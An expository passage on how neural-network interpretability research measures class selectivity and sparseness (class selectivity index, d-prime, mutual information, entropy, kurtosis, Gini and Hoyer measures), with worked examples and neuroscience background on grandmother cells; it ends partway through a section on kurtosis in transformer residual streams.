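# Class selectivity, kurtosis and the causal importance of selective units in neural networks

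## Units, activations and what selective means

Class selectivity is the degree to which a single unit in a neural network responds more strongly to one class of input than to the others. A unit that is active for photographs of cats and close to zero for everything else has high class selectivity, while a unit that is equally active for all photographs has none. Kurtosis, a statistic that describes the shape of a distribution, measures a similar property without class labels. It is high when a unit's activity consists mostly of values near zero with a few very large ones. Researchers compute these measures because a highly selective unit seems easy to interpret in a network that is otherwise hard to interpret. People tend to call such a unit "the cat unit" and assume that the network uses it to recognise cats. Much research since 2018 has tested that assumption by deleting selective units,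 training networks to have more or fewer of them, and setting their values by hand.

### Units, layers and classes

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each a list of numbers calculated from the previous layer. Each entry in the list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. To calculate an activation, the network multiplies the previous layer's activations by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In image networks this function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Activations after a ReLU are therefore never negative, and a neuron's activation can be zero for a large share of inputs. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the final output is close to the right answers.

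Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, apply one small set of weights (a filter) at many positions across the picture, producing a grid of activations called a feature map, or channel. Every position in the grid reacts to the same pattern in a different place, so researchers commonly treat the whole map as one unit and summarise it by a single number, such as its average. Many of the experiments on selectivity use AlexNet, a network from 2012. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its first layer as 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, each moving across the image four pixels at a time. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists 256 feature maps of 13 by 13 positions for AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which makes 43,264 activations but only 256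 units. The next two layers have 4,096 neurons each and no grid, so each neuron counts as a unit.

A class is one of the labels an image classifier chooses between. ImageNet, the usual training set for AlexNet, contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "tiger shark". The network's last layer has one neuron per class, and a function called softmax turns their values into probabilities. These output neurons are selective by design, since training ties each one to its class. The hidden units, which sit between input and output, are the interesting cases because training doesn't assign them to classes.

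Suppose a classifier has four classes, and a researcher records one hidden unit's activations while the network processes three labelled images from each class. The numbers are invented.

| Class | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Ship | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column gives the unit's class-conditional means, and the way its activation varies from class to class is its tuning. Most people would call this unit selective for cats, and it also scores high on the class selectivity index, which compares the highest class mean (here 3.0) with the average over the other classes (0.5). But one of the cat pictures produces no response, and one of the ship pictures produces a larger response than two of the three dog pictures. The table also doesn't show what in the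 cat pictures drives the unit, which could be ears, fur, or a sofa in the background.

### A habit from neuroscience

Researchers were describing cells by the stimulus that excites them most long before these networks existed. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, reported on 303 cells in the brains of anaesthetised cats facing a screen with patterns of light. Many of the cells responded best to a narrow slit of light at a particular angle, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. A cell's preferred stimulus is only the best of those tested, and some cells were harder to characterise. One did not respond to round spots of any size, and Hubel and Wiesel found the horizontal slit that drove it only by trial and error with many shapes.

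In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that if cells early in the visual system respond to slits and edges, cells further along might respond to whole objects. He called these "gnostic" neurons, but the name that stuck was "grandmother cells". *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) traces that name to a humorous story Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon locates some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother. The surgeon removes these cells from Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel, who afterwards understands what a mother is but has no idea of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Researchers came to use the term for a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing. They later ran a similar experiment on artificial networks, deleting selective units to see what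 was lost.

The opposing view is that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity over many cells, each of which also helps represent many other things. Horace Barlow, whose 1972 article proposed a "neuron doctrine" to explain perception by the activity of single cells, took an intermediate position. He thought one cell was too little to capture a percept and proposed a small number of "cardinal" cells instead. According to Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Barlow has also supported grandmother cells, as has the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. Roy supports the idea too.

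Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, point out that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a human neuron that was named after the actress Jennifer Aniston because it responded to different pictures of her. The same neuron also responded to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow without Aniston in it. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, notes that the term "grandmother cell" never became precise either. Neuroscientists did not settle whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether her voice and the smell of her house should count. Bowers, Martin and Gale, who defend grandmother cells, concede that most of their field believes in distributed patterns, but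 they attribute this to poorly chosen tests in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

Researchers working on artificial networks adopted both the idea and its vocabulary. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, cited "grandmother neurons" as their inspiration when they trained a network on ten million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and looked for a unit that responded to faces. Zhou and colleagues studied a network trained to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, and asked paid annotators what the image regions that most excited each unit had in common. The annotators often named objects, although the training labels had named only scenes, and Zhou and colleagues called these units "object detectors". In 2020, Gale and colleagues listed researchers who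 reported grandmother cells in networks, others who reported object detectors but no grandmother cells, and others who stressed distributed representation. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in networks, tasks and measures.

### Three separate questions

Calling a unit a "cat detector" conflates how narrowly the unit responds with whether the network depends on it and whether a person can understand it.

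Measuring how narrowly a unit responds requires recorded activations and, for class selectivity, a set of labels. The result depends on which labels are used. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this with a classic model of reading in which a layer of letter units feeds a layer of word units. The unit for an initial *t* is perfectly selective among letters in that position, yet it is active for "time", "take" and every other word that begins with *t*. The letter layer is therefore local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words. Similarly, an image unit that responded only to wheels would look narrow if the labels were object parts but rather broad if they were vehicle types.

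Testing whether a network depends on a unit requires intervening on the unit, because recording its activations is not enough. The usual intervention is ablation, which fixes the unit's activation at zero or at its average. The unit's importance is the size of the resulting change in the network's performance or output. The present dispute began when *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance.

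A person understands a unit if they can say what it responds to and, ideally, predict its activation on a new image. A narrowly tuned unit can still be hard to understand, because it might respond to only one image in ten thousand and those images might have nothing visible in common. Conversely, a unit that detects vertical edges is easy to understand but has almost no class selectivity, because cats, ships and trucks all have vertical edges.

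Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, attribute the confusion partly to the appeal of single units. Networks have so many dimensions that people are glad to focus on one, and a picture or label for a single neuron is satisfying whether or not it is faithful. They argue that this satisfaction encourages researchers to assume, without checking, that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the task and that its behaviour is typical of the whole network.

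### Information carried and information used

A unit can carry information that the network never uses. *Grandmother cells* (Thomas and French, 2016) explains this with an imaginary food-serving machine. A neural network takes in data about a customer, such as weight, blood sugar and heart rate, and four of its outputs drive the mechanisms that serve pie, salad, noodles or steak. A fifth output, which learns from the same data, drives a lamp that turns a different color for each food. Anyone watching the lamp can tell which food is coming, but cutting the lamp's wire would not change what the machine serves.

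Thomas and French distinguish three ways in which a brain could contain grandmother cells. "Dead-end" cells receive information but pass nothing on to the cells that produce behaviour. "Bottleneck" cells are almost the only route from the distributed pattern to behaviour, so losing a few of them would remove only the ability to recognise one particular grandmother. "Integrated" cells feed into behaviour alongside the many broadly tuned cells that already drive it, so losing them would make little or no difference. Thomas and French consider integrated cells the most likely of the three in brains, though defenders of grandmother cells would dispute this. The tuning could be identical in all three cases, so an experimenter who only recorded from the cells could not tell which kind they were.

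The integrated arrangement is probably the relevant one for artificial networks. A hidden unit normally has outgoing weights, so a pure dead end is an extreme case, but the next layer may weight the unit weakly or receive the same information from many other units.

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for an output, meaning that the network cannot produce the output without it. Switching a unit on tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that activating it is enough to produce the output. Neurobiologists reserve the term "command neuron" for a cell that meets both conditions for some behaviour: stimulating the cell sets off the behaviour, and removing it makes the behaviour impossible to evoke. Most units need not meet both. If two units carry the same signal and either one can drive the output, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so deleting them one at a time will make both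 look useless. Gross makes the same point about brains, where many cells might represent one grandmother and the loss of one or two might go unnoticed.

Whether a network needs a particular unit is a different question from whether it needs selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) stresses that deleting a unit from a trained network shows only what happens to a network that learned its task with the unit in place. It cannot show whether the network could have learned the task equally well without developing selective units. Testing that requires discouraging selectivity from the start of training. Leavitt and Morcos describe the remaining question, whether selectivity benefits a network, as one of sufficiency, a looser sense of the word than the one that applies to a single unit.

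### Concepts that do not fit single units

A network's concepts may not correspond to its individual units. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, such as violins and fire engines. A polysemantic unit can still have a high class selectivity index if only one of its concepts is among the classes. Plaut and McClelland similarly called a neuron "multiplex" if it responds to apparently unrelated things, and they distinguished this from sparsity, the fraction of neurons that any one thing activates.

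Superposition is a common explanation for polysemantic units: the network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share. One can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A feature is axis-aligned if it belongs to a single unit, and in superposition it is instead a direction that combines several units, packed in among other directions that overlap with it slightly. (The "superposition catastrophe" that Gale and colleagues discuss is a different matter, namely the ambiguous blend that arises when a network has to keep several distributed patterns active at once.)

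Sparse autoencoder features are an attempt to recover such directions. Researchers train a second network to express the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions, chosen for each input from a large learned set. Each direction in the set is a feature. Le and colleagues' network was also a sparse autoencoder, but it learned from images rather than from another network's activations. A feature has an activation for every input, as a neuron does, so researchers can measure its tuning, delete it or turn it up in the same way.

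## The class selectivity index

Most experiments on class selectivity measure it with the class selectivity index, which summarizes a unit's tuning as a number between 0 and 1. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* adapted the index from those neuroscientists use to compare a cell's responses to different kinds of stimulus. Gale and colleagues call it class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS.

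### Computing the index

The class selectivity index is calculated from a unit's activations, recorded after the ReLU while the network processes a set of labelled images. If the unit is a feature map, its activations are first averaged over all positions, so that each image yields one number. Averaging discards the location and extent of the activation, so a 13 by 13 map with an activation of 169 at one position and zero elsewhere yields the same number as a map with an activation of 1 everywhere.

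The second step is to average these numbers over all the images of each class, which gives the class-conditional means. The highest of them is M. The average of the remaining class means is R. The index is their difference divided by their sum:

index = (M − R) / (M + R + ε)

The last term, ε, is a tiny constant, which *Selectivity considered harmful* sets to 0.0000001. It matters only for dead units, which never activate. Their M and R are both zero, so without ε the formula would divide zero by zero. With ε, a dead unit scores 0, the same as a unit that is equally active for every class.

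The cat unit from the table in the previous section has an M of 3.0 and an R of 0.5, so its index is 2.5 divided by 3.5, or 0.71. A unit with a mean of 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for each of the others scores 0.8. The index depends only on the ratio of M to R, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by ten does not change it. A ratio of nine to one gives a score of 0.8, and a ratio of two to one gives one third.

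Typical units are much less selective than the phrase "cat unit" suggests. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports a mean index of 0.22 for ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 0.35 for ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. (ResNets are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and the number in each name is the number of layers.) A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its favourite class as to the average of the others.

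### Negative activations

The formula only works if neither mean is negative. If M is 0.5 and R is −0.4, the index is 9, and if M is 0.3 and R is −0.5, it is −4. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but other functions can produce negative values, including the leaky ReLU and the GELU, which is common in newer networks.

For leaky ReLUs, *Selectivity considered harmful* subtracts the unit's lowest activation from all its activations before computing the index. This keeps the index between 0 and 1 but makes it depend on that minimum. If the cat unit had a minimum of −1 and the same class means as before, the shift would raise M to 4.0 and R to 1.5, lowering the index from 0.71 to 0.45.

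*Feature contamination* (2024) instead puts absolute values in the denominator to measure units in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. This also keeps the score in range, but a unit whose two means have opposite signs scores practically 1, even if the means are 0.01 and −0.01. The paper also replaces R with the average over all classes, including the favourite. With ten classes, a unit that responds to only one then scores 0.82 rather than 1, so the paper's scores are not directly comparable with the others.

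### The number of classes

A unit can respond to several classes and still have a high index. Suppose a unit is equally active for 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and silent for the other 990. M is its mean activity for one of the ten, and R averages the other nine with 990 zeros, so R is less than one hundredth of M and the index is about 0.98. If a unit is equally active for 5 of 10 classes and silent for the rest, R is four ninths of M and the index is only about 0.38.

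A unit that is equally active for k of C classes and silent for the rest has an index of (C − k) / (C + k − 2). Its score can therefore change a great deal with the number of classes in the dataset, even if the unit itself doesn't change. A unit that responds equally to the same ten classes and no others scores 0 on a dataset that contains only those ten, 0.36 on a dataset of 20 classes, 0.83 on one of 100 and 0.98 on one of 1,000. This makes it risky to compare an average index from CIFAR-10 with one from ImageNet.

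Having many classes also raises the index by chance, because M is the largest of many noisy averages. A unit whose activations are unrelated to class, with a standard deviation equal to their mean, would score roughly 0.2 on ImageNet's validation set. That set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the highest class mean would typically be almost 50% above the average. On the CIFAR-10 test set, with ten classes of 1,000 images each, the same unit would score about 0.03.

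### Spread within a class

The formula uses only class means, so the index does not depend on how much a unit's activation varies within a class. The cat unit's activations for its three cat pictures were 4.0, 0.0 and 5.0. If all three had been 3.0, the unit would have been a far more reliable sign of a cat, but its index would still have been 0.71.

*Selectivity considered harmful* gives the extreme example of a unit that responds to only ten cat images. It would score a perfect 1, although it would miss the other 990 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. Gale and colleagues describe a milder case in a real network, an AlexNet neuron that scores 0.92 for monarch butterflies although 72 of the butterfly images (5.8%) don't activate it at all. Measures that count individual images, such as precision, recall and informedness, can give such a unit a very different score.

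The index has lasted despite these defects, partly because it is easy to compute and similar to older measures. It is also differentiable, so researchers can add it to a training loss.

### One score per class

The index compares only the class that activates the unit most with the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) computes the same ratio for every class, and the highest score is the ordinary index. The cat unit would get 0.71 for cats, −0.08 for dogs, −0.45 for ships and −1 for trucks. These scores show that dogs activate the unit second most, but far less than cats. Researchers can also use them to test whether deleting the unit harms performance on the classes that activate it most.

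They also compute a class correlation, which is the correlation between a unit's activation and the probability the network assigns to a class. Unlike the index, it reflects variation from image to image. But it also depends on the network's output, and *Selectivity considered harmful* rejects such measures for experiments that test how selectivity affects accuracy.

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different statistic. This statistic uses only the images that activate a neuron most strongly and weights each image's label by its relative activation. A high score describes the neuron's strongest activations but gives little information about its response to ordinary images.

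### The neuroscientists' rule and d-prime

Neuroscientists who study face cells usually fix the two categories, faces and other objects, in advance. Their face selectivity index is the response to faces minus the response to other objects, divided by the sum of the two. By a common convention, a cell is face-selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects, which means an index of at least one third. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, applied this rule to artificial units, using 50 faces and 50 other objects. They measured each response relative to the unit's response to a blank image, so it could be negative. They set the index to 1 if only the response to objects was negative, and to −1 if only the response to faces was negative.

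The one-third threshold is a convention. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* requires only a 30% stronger response to faces than to houses, which is an index of 0.13. The threshold also doesn't transfer well to the class selectivity index, because a unit that was equally active for 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and inactive for the rest would just pass it. Even with faces, the result depends on the comparison images. Raman and Hosoya acknowledge that some of the face-selective units in their lower layers might be simple feature detectors that passed the test because of the statistics of face images.

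The statistic d-prime accounts for the spread of responses, which the index leaves out. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, used it for cells in the face-processing areas of macaque monkeys. They divided the difference between the mean responses to faces and to objects by the square root of the average of the two variances. For the cat unit, d-prime between cats and everything else is about 1.5. If the unit's three cat activations were all 3.0 instead of 4.0, 0.0 and 5.0, d-prime would rise to about 4.7. D-prime also works with negative activations, because adding a constant to every response changes neither the difference nor the spread.

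Shi and colleagues counted a cell as face-selective if its d-prime was at least 0.2, and slightly more than half of the cells they recorded met this threshold. The threshold is lenient. If the responses of a cell with a d-prime of 0.2 followed bell curves of equal width for faces and objects, a person guessing "face" or "object" from one response would be right about 54% of the time.

### Mutual information and entropy

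Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, usually in bits. It can be high even if the unit does not respond mainly to one class. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* acknowledges that the class selectivity index gives low scores to units that are slightly informative about all the classes, and uses mutual information as a check because it should identify such units.

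Class selectivity and mutual information can change in opposite directions. The same paper compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values during training to a standard mean and spread. Feature maps in the networks with batch normalization had substantially lower class selectivity but higher mutual information, probably because each carried information about several classes.

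Researchers who study language models often use entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread over categories. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced a version for finding neurons that respond to particular languages. For each language, the method estimates the probability that a neuron's activation exceeds zero on a token (a word or word fragment). It then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and computes their entropy. The entropy is zero for a neuron that is active for only one language and highest for one that is equally active for all of them.

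The method keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so it will label some neurons as language-specific in any model. Rescaling also hides how often a neuron is active. A neuron that fired on one French token in a million and on nothing else would have an entropy of zero, so the method also requires a minimum activation probability. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron can meet these criteria while responding to several languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still applies the measure to neurons and, in an adapted form, to sparse autoencoder features.

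The table below gives scores for four invented units on ten equally common classes. Each unit has the same activation for every image of a given class, and entropy is computed over classes as it is over languages.

| Unit | Class selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active for one class only | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Equally active for five classes | 0.38 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
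| A different level for each class, from 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Equally active for all ten classes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.32 |

The third unit identifies every class perfectly, but it has a lower class selectivity index than the first two. Entropy does not distinguish it from the fourth unit, which carries no information about class, because this method records only whether a unit is active, not how strongly.

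### Selectivity and depth

In trained image classifiers, the class selectivity index tends to rise from the early layers to the late ones. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found this in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. In AlexNet, Gale and colleagues found a much lower average index in the fifth convolutional layer than in the two layers that follow it. Of the 2,239 neurons they examined in the second of those two layers, 1,487 scored above 0.9. With 1,000 classes, though, a unit could score that high while being equally active for as many as 53 of them.

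A plausible explanation is that early layers detect edges and textures, which occur in pictures of almost everything, while the last hidden layers have to give the output information that distinguishes the classes. Selectivity doesn't rise steadily with depth, however. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, divided a ResNet-50 into four successive modules. At the end of training, the last module was the most selective. Selectivity increased from layer to layer within the third and fourth modules, but was roughly level within the second and decreased within the first.

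*Selectivity considered harmful* leaves the output layer out of its averages because output neurons are selective by design, and including them would raise the average without measuring anything about the hidden units. It also averages within each layer before averaging across layers, since deeper layers usually have more units. In the 11-layer CIFAR-10 network, for example, the last three layers contain 1,536 of the 2,816 feature maps, so a plain average over units would mostly describe the layers where selectivity is highest.

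## Kurtosis and measures of sparseness

The class selectivity index, mutual information and entropy all depend on categories that a researcher chooses in advance. Measures of sparseness describe how unevenly a unit's activity is spread across the inputs. Researchers compute them from the unit's activations alone, so they can use unlabelled text or video. However, these measures do not show whether the inputs that activate a unit have anything in common.

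### Kurtosis

Kurtosis compares the fourth power of a unit's deviations from its mean with the square of its variance:

kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / [mean of (x − μ)²]²

Here x is the unit's activation for one input and μ is its mean activation over all inputs. Because of the fourth power, a deviation of 10 adds 10,000 times as much to the numerator as a deviation of 1, but only 100 times as much to the variance. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its mean and variance. Excess kurtosis subtracts this 3, so a Gaussian scores 0. Researchers call both versions "kurtosis", which can mislead, because a value of 2 means lighter tails than a Gaussian's without the subtraction and heavier tails with it.

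The cat unit from the first section has a kurtosis of 3.4, close to a Gaussian's 3, even though seven of its twelve activations are zero and none is negative. The single activation of 5.0 contributes about three quarters of the numerator in the kurtosis formula.

By the 1990s, vision researchers were using kurtosis to measure sparseness. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, applied visual codes of different bandwidths to 55 natural scenes and found that kurtosis peaked when the bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. He proposed that such codes are effective because they respond sparsely to natural scenes, and he equated a sparse response histogram with one that has high kurtosis.

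### Lifetime and population sparseness

Lifetime sparseness describes one unit's activations over many inputs, while population sparseness describes the activations of many units for one input. The same formulas apply to both, and according to Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), earlier studies seemed to treat the two as interchangeable. They credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out that the distinction matters.

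Lifetime sparseness and population sparseness can differ completely. Suppose that 100 units are all silent for 99 inputs and all equally active for the hundredth. Every unit has a very high lifetime sparseness, but the only input that produces a response activates the whole population. Now suppose that one unit is equally active for every input and the other 99 are always silent. The population response to each input is as sparse as possible, but the active unit has no lifetime sparseness.

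In real brains, the selectivity of individual neurons and the sparseness of the population response can also rise together. Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from neurons in awake macaques viewing natural scenes. Stimulating the area around a neuron's classical receptive field (the part of the scene that drives the neuron directly) increased both.

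Class selectivity is a property of one unit over many inputs, so lifetime sparseness is the closer relative.

### Measures based on distance from zero

Kurtosis depends on how far activations lie from their mean, whereas most other measures of sparseness depend on how far they lie from zero, a more natural reference point for a unit that is either silent or active.

The Treves-Rolls measure is the square of the mean activation divided by the mean of the squared activations:

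a = (mean of x)² / mean of x²

Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls derived it from an analysis of how much information neural networks can store, as *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* recounts. It equals 1 if the unit is equally active for all N inputs and 1/N if the unit is active for only one, so low values mean high sparseness. Vinje and Gallant reversed the direction and stretched the scale to run from 0 to 1:

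S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/N)

*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* writes the same quantity as the variance divided by the mean square, with the same rescaling. This form makes it easier to see that a unit is sparse if its activation varies a lot relative to its mean. The cat unit has an a of 0.31 and an S of 0.75.

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) computed S for AlexNet with five images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The median was 0.90 in each of the two hidden layers with 4,096 neurons, and much lower in the first four convolutional layers. A unit that switched on for one image in ten and stayed off for the rest would also score 0.90, so a typical neuron in these layers may respond to more than a single class.

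The Hoyer measure uses the sum of the activations and the square root of the sum of their squares:

Hoyer = (√N − Σx / √Σx²) / (√N − 1)

The Hoyer measure also runs from 0 to 1, and the cat unit scores 0.62. The ratio in its formula equals √(Na), so the Hoyer measure and S always rank units in the same order when the number of inputs is the same, though their values differ.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. One sorts the activations from smallest to largest, so that x₍ₖ₎ is the kth smallest, and computes

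Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (x₍ₖ₎ / Σx) × (N − k + ½) / N

A unit that is equally active for every input scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one of many inputs scores almost 1. The cat unit scores 0.71.

The simplest measure is the fraction of inputs that activate the unit, which is 5/12 for the cat unit. This fraction ignores the size of the activations, so an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one of 1,000. It also depends on a threshold. Zero is the obvious choice after a ReLU, but there is no obvious choice for units that rarely output exactly zero or for recordings from brains. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, for instance, counts a recorded unit as active only if it produces more than four spikes.

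Negative activations distort the Treves-Rolls measure, as they do the class selectivity index. A unit that alternates between 1 and −1 has a mean of zero, so its a is also zero and it appears extremely sparse, although its activation is never zero. Taking absolute values first avoids this problem, which kurtosis does not have.

### A unit that is either on or off

The differences between the measures are easiest to see in a unit that has an activation of 1 for a fraction p of inputs and 0 for the rest. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The average fourth power of its deviations is p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴, which simplifies to p(1 − p) × (1 − 3p(1 − p)). Dividing by the squared variance gives

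kurtosis = (1 − 3p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

For this unit, a = p. If the number of inputs is large, S and the Gini index are both 1 − p, and the Hoyer measure is 1 − √p.

| Fraction of inputs that activate the unit | Kurtosis | S | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 998 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
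| 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kurtosis is the same for a unit that is active on a fraction p of inputs as for one that is active on 1 − p. A unit that is on for 99% of inputs is usually close to its mean, and the rare inputs on which it is off produce the same heavy tail as rare activity. Selecting units by high kurtosis will therefore include units that are almost always active as well as ones that are rarely active, and the mean activation or the active fraction is needed to separate them. The other measures in the table don't have this problem.

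A unit that is on for about 21% of inputs and off for the rest has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a normal distribution, so this value alone does not show that a unit's activations are normally distributed. The number of inputs also limits how high kurtosis can be. A unit that is active for only one of N inputs has a kurtosis of about N − 2, which is 98 for 100 inputs and 9,998 for 10,000.

### Outliers and rectified noise

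A ReLU produces some sparseness by itself. If its input is Gaussian noise with mean zero, the unit outputs zero half the time. The resulting activations have a kurtosis of 5.4, an S of 0.68 and a Gini index of 0.71. Neither a kurtosis above 3 nor an S well above zero therefore shows that a unit has learned anything.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, found sparse activity in two image classifiers, AlexNet and a VGG network, although the training did not require it. They attribute this partly to the ReLU. Units were much less sparse in a version of AlexNet they trained with a sigmoid, a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero.

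One extreme value can change kurtosis far more than the ReLU does. Suppose the noisy unit processes 10,000 inputs and one of them produces an activation 50 times the unit's mean. Kurtosis rises from 5.4 to about 107, which is higher than that of a unit that is fully on for 1% of inputs and off for the rest. S rises only from 0.68 to 0.70, and the Gini index hardly changes. A corrupted image or an unusual token could have this effect, so a high kurtosis is weak evidence of sparseness until someone has checked the inputs that produced it.

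The choice of measure often matters less when researchers compare whole layers. Zhuang and colleagues showed their networks synthetic textures that shared many statistics with natural textures, and noise that matched the natural textures only in frequency content. Layers with sparser units tended to respond more strongly to the synthetic textures relative to the noise. The result was qualitatively the same with lifetime sparseness, kurtosis, the fraction of inputs that left a unit silent, and population sparseness.

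### Six criteria

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) proposed six criteria for a good measure of sparseness, four of which economists had already used for wealth inequality. Each criterion describes a change to a set of non-negative numbers and how that change should affect the score.

| Criterion | Change | Sparseness should |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Take from a larger value and give to a smaller one, without reversing their order | Fall |
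| Scaling | Multiply every value by the same positive number | Stay the same |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to every value | Fall |
| Cloning | Duplicate the whole set | Stay the same |
| Bill Gates | Make one value larger and larger | Rise |
| Babies | Add zeros | Rise |

Of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard compared, only the Gini index satisfies all six criteria. The Hoyer measure fails only Cloning, and for large sets it fails only slightly. Hurley and Rickard did not include the Treves-Rolls measure, but 1 − a also satisfies all six. Rescaling 1 − a to get S introduces a small dependence on N, so S fails Cloning in the same way as the Hoyer measure.

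The verdict on kurtosis in "Comparing Measures of Sparsity" may not apply to ordinary kurtosis, because the paper uses a different formula, the sum of x⁴ divided by the square of the sum of x². This formula does not subtract the mean, so unlike ordinary kurtosis it distinguishes a rarely active unit from an almost always active one. Ordinary kurtosis violates Rising Tide because adding a constant to every value leaves it unchanged, when sparseness should fall. It also violates Robin Hood, which requires sparseness to fall when values become more equal. Changing the values 0, 1, 3 and 5 to 0, 2, 3 and 4 lowers the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.36 but raises kurtosis from 1.57 to 1.85. Finally, it violates Babies, which requires sparseness to rise when a zero is added. If a unit is on for 99 of 100 inputs, adding one more input that leaves it silent cuts its kurtosis from 98 to about 49.

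Hurley and Rickard also applied the measures to sets of zeros and ones. Their version of kurtosis barely increased as the ones became rarer, then rose sharply when almost none were left. They consider this a concern for anyone optimizing sparseness, because the score gives little indication of progress until the set is already quite sparse.

### Random firing

None of these measures distinguishes a class detector from a unit that fires at random. In a dataset with 100 classes of 1,000 images each, suppose one unit is on for every image of one class and no others, and another is on for 1,000 images drawn at random from the whole dataset. Both have a kurtosis of 98, an S of 0.99, a Hoyer measure of 0.90 and a Gini index of 0.99, because they have the same activations in a different order. Measures that use the class labels do distinguish them. The detector has a class selectivity index of 1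 and carries 0.08 bits of information about the class, while the random unit would typically have an index of about 0.3 by chance and carry almost no information.

Sparseness measures don't use class labels, which can also be an advantage. A unit that responded only to watermarks might score close to zero on the class selectivity index if watermarks were equally common in every class, but its high sparseness would at least be a reason to examine it.

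### Kurtosis across the residual stream

Language models are usually transformers, in which each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each number in the list is a coordinate. The layers read and write through weight matrices that can mix the coordinates in any way, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that computes the same function. In theory, then, a single coordinate should be no more meaningful than any other direction. If the coordinates are special in practice, researchers say that the stream has a privileged basis.

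Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used kurtosis to test this in a model with 200 million parameters. For each token, they computed the kurtosis of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates, then averaged over many tokens. This is a population measure, since it describes many coordinates for one input.

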